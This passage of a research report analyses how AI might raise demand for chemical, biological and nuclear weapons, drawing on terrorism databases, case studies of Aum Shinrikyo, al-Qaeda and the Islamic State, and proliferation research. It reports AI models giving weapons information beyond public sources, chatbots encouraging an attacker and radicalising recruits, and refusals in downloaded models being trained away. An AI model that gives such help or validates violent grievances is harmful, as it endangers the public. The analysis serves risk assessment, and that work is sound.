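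AI developers could restore some of the restraint by training models to refuse such work and by reporting suspicious use. These measures would work only while a government relied on the developer's service. If it ran a downloaded model on its own computers, it could try to train the refusals away, and the developer would not see any suspicious use to report.

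## Ideology and strategy: armed groups and lone attackers

For a long time, specialists doubted that armed groups had much reason to kill on a large scale. The best-known version of this view comes from RAND Corporation analyst Brian Jenkins, who, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008), said at a 1975 meeting in Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead."

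On one view, terrorism is a form of publicity. A group kills a few people so that millions will pay attention to its cause, and beyond some point more deaths lose it sympathy without drawing much more attention. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons. He thought a nuclear explosion was among the least likely terrorist threats because mass casualties could alienate the population, and he considered hoaxes and minor nuclear incidents more plausible.

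The groups of the day, such as the IRA in Northern Ireland and the Red Brigades in Italy, fitted the claim well. In the 1990s Bruce Hoffman, whom Jenkins had mentored at RAND, argued that it was becoming outdated. As Judith Miller recounts in *Catastrophe Update*, Hoffman thought that religious aims were replacing nationalist and political ones and that religious militants would kill far more people. His evidence included the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. By 2006 Jenkins largely agreed, writing that many terrorists, though not all, now wanted both a large audience and many deaths.

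Even so, a group that wants to kill thousands of people does not necessarily want to kill millions. Jenkins also observed that terrorism had been growing about ten times deadlier every fifteen years. If that trend had continued for the worst single attacks, one of them would have killed around 30,000 people by 2016, and none has come close. The attacks of 11 September 2001 disproved his original claim for attacks that kill thousands, but it may still hold for most groups when the deaths would number in the millions.

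### Four uses for a biological weapon

A framework from 2024 sorts bioterrorism by what the attackers want to achieve:

- **Mobilization:** winning attention, recruits and support for a cause.
- **Intimidation:** frightening people into changing how they behave.
- **Attrition:** imposing costs on a stronger enemy until it gives in.
- **Annihilation:** destroying the enemy, or society as a whole.

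Biological weapons are a poor substitute for guns and bombs when a group wants to mobilize supporters or intimidate people. They are harder to obtain and use, and a group can already frighten people with a rifle or a truck. The public is also likely to turn against anyone who uses a biological weapon, which would defeat the purpose of a group looking for recruits.

Attackers who pursue attrition or annihilation have more reason to want a weapon of mass destruction because the damage itself serves their aim. A small group can't wear down a large country with a few bombs, let alone destroy it. Groups with these aims also care less about public opinion, so they have more reason to try to get one as the weapons become easier to make.

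The argument is stronger for annihilation than for attrition. A campaign of attrition works only if the enemy believes that the attacks will stop once it concedes, and a group cannot stop an epidemic on demand. A group pursuing attrition would therefore have more use for a poison or a noncontagious disease than for a contagious one.

The framework is also easier to apply to past cases than to future ones. Groups can have several aims at once, and analysts often infer the aim from the weapon, which makes the framework hard to disprove. A better test is to start from what a group said and did in general, and then check whether its choice of weapon follows.

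### Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group seeking annihilation. The cult held apocalyptic beliefs, had tens of thousands of followers, received hundreds of millions of dollars from them, and recruited scientists from among Japan's best students. Aum first tried to make biological weapons, failed, and turned to chemical ones. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, or 14 by some counts. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, takes this as a sign that such weapons were hard to make even for people with money and training.

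Aum's order of preference fits the framework, since it tried biological weapons before settling for something easier. But Aum is only one group, and few other violent organisations have combined a belief in the end of the world with that much money and scientific talent.

Al-Qaeda's aims are harder to classify. Its leaders wanted to drive the United States out of the Muslim world by inflicting more harm than it would tolerate, a strategy of attrition. But Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, also quotes them citing religious duty and deterrence. Osama bin Laden called acquiring these weapons a "Muslim religious duty". Saif al-Adel, now the group's de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that only the possession of such weapons would deter America, Europe and Russia, and that using them would depend on what the enemy did. Bin Laden had similarly claimed to a Pakistani journalist in November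 2001 that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

The four strategies do not include deterrence, which is the motive in the security model. Al-Qaeda's leaders talked about deterrence as if they ran a threatened state. They may have meant it, or they may have liked how it sounded. Either way, their statements show that an armed group can want a weapon without having decided to use it.

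Al-Qaeda made serious efforts to acquire weapons of mass destruction before 2001. It recruited Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, and Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain, to work on anthrax in Afghanistan, but they had not produced a usable weapon when American forces arrived. Bin Laden also met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who showed him a sketch of a bomb. Accounts differ on what nuclear material the group obtained. Harmouch reports that it paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan, which tested as genuine, while Bergen thinks it very likely bought radioactive waste.

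Al-Qaeda never carried out a successful attack of this kind on the United States. Harmouch attributes this to two decades of pressure from intelligence agencies, which broke up laboratories and killed or captured specialists, while Bergen puts more weight on the technical barriers. Both explanations are plausible, and neither requires al-Qaeda to have lost interest. AI matters more if the main obstacle was technical. If it was pressure, the risk has grown since American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, with or without AI.

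Harmouch argues that the interest is as strong as ever. The evidence is mostly a series of al-Qaeda texts from 2022 to 2025. In one, the late deputy leader Abu Muhammad al-Masri urged jihadists to fund weapons research and to place talented young people in leading universities. Another described how COVID-19 had left the economies of major nations "in ruin", which is how a group interested in attrition would see a pandemic. The texts are good evidence that senior figures still want these weapons, or want others to think so. They are much weaker evidence of a programme, because a book is easy to publish. Harmouch, who runs a security consultancy, acknowledges that direct evidence of current work on biological or chemical weapons is limited. Some of the other signs are weak. For instance, Harmouch lists uranium that British officials found at Heathrow in December 2022, which nobody has formally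 linked to any group.

CTC Sentinel's *Going Viral*, written after the worst of the pandemic, concluded that COVID-19 was unlikely to change the bioterrorism threat much and that such attacks would probably remain rare.

The Islamic State had the most resources of the three. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had set off crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. According to the CIA officer who ran operations against the network, the explosions caused all the deaths. The Islamic State used similar devices dozens of times against Iraqi and Syrian Kurdish forces, and from 2015 to 2017 it made low-concentration mustard gas.

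Most of this was battlefield use by a group defending territory, which the four strategies also leave out. The Islamic State's motives there were closer to a weak army's than to a cult's. Abroad, its motive was closer to intimidation. It could mount only a few attacks in Europe, so it had reason to make each one as frightening as possible, and it explored a biological toxin for that purpose. If intimidation gives little reason to want biological weapons, as the framework claims, the Islamic State should have kept to guns and bombs in Europe. Its deadly attacks there did use conventional weapons, and the toxin remained a plan.

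### The record since 1990

Three famous groups are too few to show how common such attempts are. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the fullest public list. Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compile it from open sources. The list covers non-state actors with an actual or possible ideological motive, and includes plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned. From 1990 to mid-2024 it records 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks.

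| Ideology | Events | Attacks or attempts | Share of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Possibly criminal | 43 | 12 | 28% |
| Left wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Right wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| Animal rights or environment | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Other | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 | 75% |

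Over 35 years, the chemical, biological or radiological agents used in these attacks killed at least 546 people, or about 16 a year. The attacks injured at least 5,845. The true totals are probably higher because casualties are unknown for many events. START cautions that most of these incidents did not involve weapons of mass destruction, which also require an effective way of spreading the agent.

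About 84% of the attacks used chemicals. Only 28 used a biological agent, and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has involved a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing. Toxins cannot spread from person to person. The record therefore contains very little about attempts to start an epidemic, the kind of attack that worries AI researchers most. That could mean that few people want to start one, that few can, or both.

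The attacks also come in clusters. Aum caused the first peak in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq the second in 2007, and the Islamic State the third from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of attacks took place during an active insurgency. An average rate per group would be misleading because most groups never try and a handful try repeatedly. Events of all kinds have mostly declined since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten.

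Some of these patterns reflect which events get reported. The United States has 21% of the events, probably in part because its courts and newspapers publish more than most. China's government reported 22 events by one group in 1998 and only two others in the whole period. Events that were successfully kept secret would also be missing from a public database.

Abandoned plots are some of the best evidence about motive. Plotters are known to have given up on 32 plans, and in at least 12 of these cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State dropped a chemical plan, tried to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to chemicals before the police stopped it. Plotters like these wanted to kill and were willing to switch weapons to do it.

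In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian explain why most groups prefer familiar weapons. A new weapon that fails wastes money, embarrasses the group and may expose its members to arrest. Guns and several types of bomb usually work well enough, and they account for more than 80% of attacks in the last decade. Groups avoid unfamiliar weapons partly because they are difficult to use successfully. If AI made such a weapon more reliable, that reason would weaken, though the group's other reasons might not.

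### Which groups pursue these weapons

To test whether an ideology makes a group more likely to seek these weapons, researchers have to include groups that never tried, and a count of events by ideology leaves those groups out. Islamist groups account for a third of the events, but they also account for a large share of all terrorism in the period.

In *Connections Can Be Toxic*, Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer ran such a test on terrorist organisations around the world. Groups were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons if they had alliances with other groups, and also if they were based in an authoritarian country with fairly strong links to the world economy. Religious ideology had no significant effect, which contradicts both Hoffman's argument and much of the earlier case-study research.

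The finding about religion is disputed. Two analyses of a different dataset found that religious groups were more likely to pursue these weapons, and one of them found the same for Islamist actors in particular. Some of the disagreement may come from classification. The 22 anti-abortion attacks in START's database, for example, could count as religious or political. The religious category is also very broad. Aum and al-Qaeda had different goals, and most religious militants have shown no interest in such weapons. An analyst using ideology to predict pursuit would do better to consider a group's beliefs about mass killing than whether it is religious.

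Alliances are more consistently linked to the pursuit of CBRN weapons. START's *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit* reports that the insurgent organisations most likely to pursue them were well connected, had killed many people and were based in wealthy countries. The same factors did not necessarily help a group to acquire a weapon. Pursuit and acquisition therefore seem to have partly different causes among armed groups, as they do among states.

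But it is unclear whether alliances measure demand for these weapons. An ally can give a group a reason to want a weapon, or provide expertise, such as a chemist. Either would make pursuit more likely, and the data cannot separate the two effects. If allies mainly provide expertise, an isolated group with a capable AI model might start to behave more like one with allies.

All these studies have few positive cases, so reclassifying a handful of groups can change the results. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman (2023) observe in *Breaking taboos* that non-state groups rarely pursue weapons of mass destruction, despite the alarm about it, and ask why a few do.

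### Ideology as a goal and as a limit

Ideology can affect an armed group's choice of weapon by giving the group an enemy to destroy or by forbidding it to harm certain people. Analysts who consider only the first effect will overestimate how many groups want weapons of mass destruction, because many groups that hate their enemies also have people they want to protect.

Byman and Subrahmanian make this point about the Islamic State, which filmed its own atrocities but still had constituents and would not have wanted large numbers of them to die. The point applies more strongly to nationalist movements, which usually live among the people they claim to represent and often hope to govern them. A group may also depend on a government for money or shelter, and that government will not want to be blamed for an epidemic.

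These limits depend on the weapon. A group can aim a bomb or a poison at its enemies, but it cannot control whom a contagious disease infects. Concern for supporters is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid starting an epidemic than to avoid a chemical attack in a distant city. This may be why ethnonationalist groups, which should be among the most restrained, still account for 56 attacks in START's database, most of which were part of an insurgency or a local conflict.

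Ideologues can also argue that such limits don't apply. In May 2003 a Saudi cleric, Nasir al-Fahd, issued a religious ruling that permitted the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. Al-Masri later presented such weapons as fair retaliation and wrote that "no weapon is exempt, even if it is prohibited by international law." Both men were presumably answering an objection, since they would have had little need to justify such killing if everyone in their audience already accepted it. But neither argument justifies the deaths of Muslims, whom a pandemic would also kill.

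Having tens of thousands of followers did not restrain Aum. A group that expects the world to end soon has little reason to care what the public will think afterwards, and it may believe that its own members will be spared. Whether a group's leaders expect to need supporters therefore matters more for estimating risk than whether the group has them.

### People who act alone

A person acting alone has no organisation to protect and often no supporters to lose, so most of the limits described above do not apply. Such a person also lacks the help, money and discipline that an organisation can supply.

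START keeps a second database of 541 individuals who used or tried to use CBRN weapons, going back to 1932. Of the 184 who acted alone, 136 had criminal motives, while only 12 were right-wing extremists and 11 were Islamists. The typical lone user of a chemical or biological agent therefore has a private reason, such as a grudge against an employer or a business rival.

Twelve individuals in the database each killed at least five people, 203 in total, and all twelve had a criminal motive. Only one was known to have an advanced education. In a separate, smaller collection of criminal cases, Binder found that large numbers of casualties sometimes resulted from ignorance or indifference. A person who poisons the public to ruin an employer may not care how many strangers suffer. But an epidemic wouldn't serve that person's purpose, because it would hurt the employer no more than anyone else.

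The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who worked on biological weapons and could enter highly secure laboratories, sent the 2001 anthrax letters alone. The letters, which killed five people, contained slogans such as "Death to America" that made them look like the work of jihadists. If Ivins was responsible and wanted support for a vaccine programme, as Righetti suggests, his aim was closer to influencing policy than to killing large numbers of people. Binder reports that sophisticated work on biological agents by non-state actors is extremely rare and confined to criminal cases involving insiders.

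People who want notoriety have easier ways to get it. Bergen compares Ivins, one of America's leading biological weapons researchers, with Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group. Mateen killed 49 people with guns at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins killed. Someone who wants fame or revenge usually wants it soon and wants to see it happen, and a gun makes both possible. The exception would be someone attracted by the strangeness of the weapon, and a database of past attacks is of little use for estimating how many such people exist.

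A few beliefs do favour killing on the largest scale. Byman and Subrahmanian consider nihilistic individuals and cults a bigger biological threat than ordinary terrorist groups, because these individuals and cults want mass casualties or the end of the world rather than political change. The FBI now uses the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes mainly out of hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. Righetti's estimate in Section 2 started from similar beliefs about the apocalypse, humanity and overpopulation.

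None of these beliefs reliably leads to an attempt. A person who expects the apocalypse may wait for God to bring it about, and one who thinks there are too many people may respond by having no children. Environmental motives account for two of the 593 events in START's event database. The FBI's category is also much wider than the group of interest, since people who hate society may express it through vandalism, threats or a shooting. An estimate should be based on the number of people who want millions to die, feel entitled to cause those deaths, and are prepared to work at it for months. There are surely few such people, but there have probably always been some.

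### Why skill and motive rarely meet

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Yet the anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. David Manheim, a researcher interviewed for the article, says such attacks are rare because most people are busy and don't want to commit terrorism.

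Deliberate epidemics are rare partly because few people have both the intent and the ability to start one. If one person in a million would try, one in a thousand could succeed, and the two traits are unrelated, then only one person in a billion has both, or about eight people worldwide.

The traits may also make each other less likely. Becoming a good laboratory biologist takes years of patient work, and someone who does so usually has a career, colleagues and a future to lose. Those colleagues might also notice strange behaviour. People with a violent obsession, meanwhile, may struggle to finish a doctorate.

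However, technical training clearly does not protect people from extremism. Bergen and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog studied 335 extremists of several ideologies and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had been to university. But the most common subject in both studies was engineering rather than biology, and Bergen and Pandey chose successful attacks, which probably overrepresents competent plotters.

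In START's data on individuals, 105 of the 148 people whose education is known had at least some university education, but education is unknown for the other 393. Among those with a known background, the most common field was medicine, including pharmacology, and degrees in microbiology and chemical engineering were also prominent. Binder still concludes that non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

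Aum and al-Qaeda combined motive and skill in one organisation, which a lone attacker cannot do. Their leaders set the aim and recruited scientists to do the work. This is slow and risky because the group has to find, persuade and trust each recruit, and any of them could go to the police.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI removes this protection. In an essay quoted by Transformer, he writes that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". The argument is that many more people may want to kill on a huge scale than are able to, and that only a lack of ability stops some of them. If AI gives all of them the ability, sooner or later one will act, even if nobody's motives change.

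Righetti's figures show how large the effect could be. Taken at face value, the central values in Section 2 imply between two and three attempts a year worldwide before advanced AI. Biologists with PhDs would make fewer than 2% of these attempts but account for roughly 70% of the risk, because almost everyone else fails. In the scenario with a capable AI model and no safeguards, the biologists' share of the risk falls to about a fifth, even though their chance of success doubles. Most of the risk in that scenario comes from people with a science degree in another field, and nearly a fifth comes from people with no science degree. The rates behind this calculation are poorly supported, but multiplying them all by the same number would not change the shares.

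The argument depends on whether the malicious but average person lacks knowledge, which AI can supply. In one trial, access to an AI model made no significant difference to how 153 novices performed on a set of laboratory tasks, but the model dated from mid-2025 and AI has advanced a great deal since. In July 2026 the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reported that 15 of 27 AI models had given information about weapons of mass destruction that went beyond what was publicly available, and that a third had given real assistance. Extremists are also willing to use AI. Former members of Boko Haram have described using it for conventional attacks.

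Advice alone will help less if the person lacks patience, nerve or steady judgement. Byman and Subrahmanian note that many attacks collapse because the attackers are inexperienced or under stress. This is one reason most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about a disgruntled virologist with an AI model than about an untrained person with one. An AI model that only answers questions still leaves its user with months of careful work, and many angry people would give up. An AI agent that could plan and carry out much of that work would require less persistence of its user, so more of the people who now lose interest would remain dangerous.

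## Whether easier weapons create more would-be users

The simplest estimates of misuse risk multiply the number of capable people by a fixed attempt rate. This assumes that the difficulty of making a weapon doesn't affect how many people try, which would be true only if everyone who wanted the weapon tried to make it regardless of the odds. Some fanatics may do so, but most people weigh a hard project against the other things they could do.

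### A choice rule

Suppose that an actor attempts to get a weapon only when

chance of success × value of success − cost > value of the best alternative

The cost includes time, money and the risk of prison or, for a state, of attack by its enemies. The value of success depends on the actor's aims, such as deterring an enemy or destroying a society. The best alternative may be a different weapon or no attack at all. The chance of success is the actor's own estimate, which may be far from the true chance. Induced demand appears under this rule when actors come to think success is more likely or when the cost falls, even if nobody's hatred or fear has grown.

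Righetti's illustration in Section 2 compared a 1% chance of success after a year with a 20% chance after three months. One year-long attempt gives 0.01 expected successes, while four three-month attempts in a year give 0.8, or 80 times as many. The chance of at least one success in the year rises 59-fold, from 1% to 59%.

These figures were only illustrative, and the real gap is probably smaller. Righetti also reports that the median respondent in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave someone with a STEM bachelor's degree a 7% chance of making a virus after a year in the laboratory. Starting from 7%, the improvement would be about elevenfold.

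An 80-fold increase in the chance of success per month of effort also need not mean 80 times as many attempts. In an invented example, with all values measured in months of effort, a bombing is worth 2 to an attacker after its costs. If the harder weapon takes a year and has a 1% chance of success, the attacker will choose it only if success is worth more than 1,400. If it takes three months and has a 20% chance, that threshold falls to 25. The new would-be users are the people who value success at between 25 and 1,400. If 100 people were already above the old threshold and another 900 are in between, attempts rise tenfold. If nobody is in between, attempts do not rise. Nearly everyone places a hugely negative value on starting an epidemic, so a higher chance of success makes an attempt even less attractive to them.

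AI can also improve the alternative, the bombing. If it made the bombing worth 10 instead of 2, the threshold for the harder weapon would rise from 25 to 65. This is a realistic possibility. According to CSIS, Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device.

Righetti recommends that future researchers link the chance of success to the attempt rate in a formal model. The strength of that link differs widely across the existing inputs. Biologists with PhDs are 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory as people with STEM bachelor's degrees, and Righetti assumes they try ten times as often. Yet when AI makes the STEM group 11 times as likely to succeed, Righetti only doubles its attempt rate. If that group's attempts rose with its chance of success in the same proportion as they do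 between the two groups, the rate would rise about sixfold. Sixfold may be too high, because biologists also try more often because they are more aware that such an attack is possible, but nothing in the model shows that twofold is right either.

### Nuclear technology and the wish for a bomb

Governments have had decades to respond to easier nuclear technology, so they provide the longest record for testing induced demand. The boldest claim, from Section 1, is that technology itself drives proliferation. Ogilvie-White (1996) calls this technological determinism in *Is There a Theory of Nuclear Proliferation?*

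Stephen Meyer, who drew up one of the lists of capable states in Section 1, tested this idea in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984). He concluded that technology did not control the pace of proliferation, and that political and military factors explained countries' decisions to acquire or forgo the bomb. Later counts also show that ability is not enough. Whitlark and Mehta's *Hedging Our Bets* lists 32 states that have at some time had a working plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium, which can supply material for a bomb. Only ten states have obtained nuclear weapons, so at least 22 of the 32 never did.

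Ability may still make a state more likely to start a weapons programme if it already has some motive, a weaker claim that Meyer's test does not rule out. The main evidence is Fuhrmann's finding in *Spreading Temptation* that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. His explanation, in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, is that such help creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a body of scientific knowledge, which make the government more willing to start a weapons programme. This bureaucracy is similar to Sagan's coalition of scientists and officials, except that foreign suppliers helped to create it.

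In *Iran's Nuclear Program Unintended Consequences Nuclear Exports*, a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann adds that the effect is particularly strong when a state accumulates help and then faces an international crisis. We would expect this from the choice rule, since the help reduces the cost of a bomb and the crisis raises its value.

Miller lists other studies with similar results. They link the pursuit or acquisition of nuclear weapons to foreign help with sensitive technology, to technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to a state's own uranium, scientists and engineers. Only the results about pursuit are evidence about demand, because no state can acquire a weapon without some capability, however much it wants one.

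Miller's own test gives a less alarming result, but it covers a narrower kind of technology. He tested whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to start a weapons programme, using data on every country for each year from 1954 to 2000.

| | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
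| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

The apparently large difference in the lower half of the table comes from about four programme starts in one group and 11 in the other. After Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with reactors built or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a programme, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Countries with a basic industrial capacity, measured by their steel and electricity, had about seven times the odds of those without. States seem rarely to start a bomb programme they have little hope of finishing, although industrial countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways that might explain the gap.

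In France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, work on power reactors began after the weapons programme did. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian nuclear technology, so the desire for a bomb may explain part of the link Fuhrmann found between civilian nuclear help and weapons programmes.

Miller attributes the weak effect of nuclear power to the greater risk of detection mentioned in Section 1 and to its dependence on imports that other countries can cut off. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only twelve made the fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor. Other countries can less easily cut off access to AI, especially if a government runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Miller's result therefore gives little reason to expect AI to leave demand for weapons unchanged.

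Greater technical ability could reduce the number of states that build a bomb. Fuhrmann argued in 2025 that a country can sometimes deter its enemies just by being able to build one, and revisited the argument in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026). If he is right, better technology improves a state's chances of building a bomb but also strengthens its ability to deter enemies without one, and some governments will be content not to build it. This option is less useful to an armed group, because its enemies would have to know it could build a weapon before they were deterred, and they would then try to destroy it.

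### Warnings, a pandemic and copycats

A weapon can also attract more interest without becoming easier to make. The best-known example comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atef, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. In the message, which CTC Sentinel's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* quotes, he said al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns". The two men started a programme the next month.

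Al-Qaeda already wanted to kill many people, and Western warnings probably taught it about another way to do so rather than creating its interest in weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch traces its work on these weapons to a longstanding ambition, and the group had already tried to buy uranium in Sudan, which bin Laden left in 1996. The new programme had a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, so the warnings had hardly made it a priority.

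That is still induced demand, and it creates a problem for anyone who warns the public about AI. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Governments needed to hear this to prepare, but potential attackers could read it too.

The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that attention does not reliably lead to attempts. It killed more than a million people in the United States alone and showed the whole world how much damage a virus can do. RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (2022) examines what the Islamic State and al-Qaeda said about the pandemic and finds no sign that it increased their interest. RAND considers it unlikely, though not impossible, that either group will pursue biological weapons, given the difficulties and the easier alternatives. Both groups had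 directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, as Righetti points out, so a contagious virus may never have appealed to them much.

*Going Viral*, a CTC Sentinel article on COVID-19, predicts that the pandemic will make some groups less interested in biological weapons and others more interested. Groups with limited aims saw that nobody could control whom the virus infected, which should discourage them. Apocalyptic cults and some extreme environmentalists might find the same fact attractive. In the 1970s, for example, a Chicago group called RISE sought biological weapons to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists. Such groups are so rare that any encouragement from COVID-19 might not show for decades.

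The pandemic was a strong test of whether attention creates demand, but not of whether easier production does. People saw what a virus can do, but producing one became no easier. RAND also studied only two organisations, and a lone attacker might have drawn different conclusions and told nobody.

Some evidence suggests that individuals copy violence they hear about. Righetti cites studies suggesting that media coverage of suicides and mass shootings leads to more of them. A person can copy a shooting within days, but an attempt to start an epidemic takes months, and many imitators would lose interest before finishing. AI could make such copying more common if it shortened that time.

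Some would-be attackers also choose a weapon with a poor record. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that the poison ricin has almost always failed in terrorists' hands. He also lists suspected efforts to make it in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, none of which led to an attack. Perhaps ricin's fame attracts these people, or perhaps they overestimate their chances. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that attackers know the true odds would not have expected these continued attempts.

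### Switching weapons and keeping old ones

An easier weapon can attract people who would otherwise have attacked in another way or not at all. Research on conventional terrorism offers more evidence about switching. In 1993 the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings but that terrorists then took more hostages in other ways, so attackers do respond to difficulty. Some of the plotters in Section 6 likewise abandoned their plots and turned to conventional attacks.

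If making one method harder pushes attackers away from it, making a method easier should draw some of them towards it. This adds little risk if they switch from one kind of bomb to another, but a great deal if they switch from a gun to a contagious virus.

Many terrorism specialists expect very few additional attackers to seek weapons of mass destruction if they become easier to make, because familiar weapons are reliable and failed experiments set attackers back (see Section 6). On New Year's Day 2025, a supporter of the Islamic State killed 14 people in New Orleans with a truck, an attack that took little skill. In the CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers somewhat better at this kind of violence rather than to produce many highly sophisticated attacks.

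Evidence from Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, supports them. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members, who had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of the Islamic State had trained Boko Haram militants in person to use AI. According to CTC Sentinel, none of this involved weapons of mass destruction. The group used AI to improve the weapons it already had. But this is only one group, and it had little reason to want an epidemic in the region where its own members live.

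A group's preference for reliable weapons depends partly on how likely it thinks the alternatives are to work, so the preference can change if the alternatives become more reliable. Al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of using several aircraft as weapons because the plan was so large and complex, but it went ahead on 11 September 2001. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves call terrorists "capable adopters" of technology that others have developed. Their argument gives good reason to expect most groups to take up a new weapon slowly, but less reason to think they never will.

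The argument is weakest for people who want to kill millions. They cannot do that with a gun or a truck, so their best alternative is worth very little to them. Better odds of success would therefore most affect the few people with the most dangerous aims.

### How AI could raise demand

AI could increase the number of attempts by improving people's odds of success, by drawing attention to these weapons, or by suggesting or encouraging an attack in conversation.

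**Better odds** of success are the best-supported reason to expect more would-be users, though all the evidence is indirect. Fuhrmann's studies, Miller's result for industrial capacity and the research on hostage-taking all suggest that actors respond to what is feasible. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, attributes the limited record of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State with CBRN weapons mainly to a lack of technical capability and difficulty getting materials. If he is right, some actors already want these weapons and are held back by poor odds. AI would supply the capability more easily than the materials. None of this evidence shows how large the effect would be.

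Attempts could rise before AI provides any real help, because people's beliefs about how much it can help affect whether they try. A widely reported laboratory trial might persuade people to try even if every public model refused to assist them. Most would fail, but some might harm people in the process. A dangerous ability that nobody knew a model had would not tempt anyone.

Al-Zawahiri's message is one well-documented example of public attention to a weapon drawing interest from would-be users, and COVID-19 is a strong counterexample. Attention probably does more to steer people who already want to kill toward a particular weapon than to make others want to kill. Developers can reduce the danger somewhat by giving governments the details of a warning privately and keeping the public version general.

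Encouragement from a chatbot could make an attack seem more worthwhile or wear down a person's reluctance. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that chatbots can validate grievances, reduce uncertainty and keep a lonely person engaged for long periods, as a human recruiter would. An al-Qaeda affiliate has reportedly produced a guide to using chatbots to radicalize recruits. Developers can test their own models for this behaviour, but extremists can also download a model and adapt it. In May 2026, Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generating models on its website.

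The argument is plausible, but Byman and Subrahmanian do not measure the effect, and they stress that most isolated people never become terrorists. At least one serious case has involved a conventional weapon. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The court that sentenced him in 2023 heard that a chatbot had encouraged him. It is hard to know whether he would have gone without that encouragement, and a crossbow attack requires far less persistence than making a virus.

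Even a very rare effect could matter, because so few people attempt such attacks now. Righetti's starting rate for people with STEM bachelor's degrees is 0.03 attempts per million people a year. If chatbots persuaded one more person in every ten million to try each year, that rate would more than quadruple.

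## How well motive can be measured

Even if motive affects the risk, AI developers may have good reason to leave it out of their estimates. Motives are hidden and can change quickly (see Section 1). A government needs years to build an enrichment plant, but a coup or a lost war can change what it wants within days. Intelligence services, which can intercept messages and recruit informants, also know far more than AI developers about who wants these weapons. On this view, a developer should measure what its AI model can do and leave motive to governments.

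Two assumptions behind this argument have sometimes been false: that ability is easier to judge than motive, and that intelligence services judge motive reasonably well.

### Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Senior officials also feared that Saddam Hussein might hand such weapons to al-Qaeda. After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991.

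The group did conclude that Saddam wanted to be able to make such weapons again once sanctions ended, chiefly because of Iran. The agencies were right that he valued these weapons but wrong about what he was doing. They took his obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he was hiding something, but he also had a reason to keep Iran unsure about weapons he no longer had.

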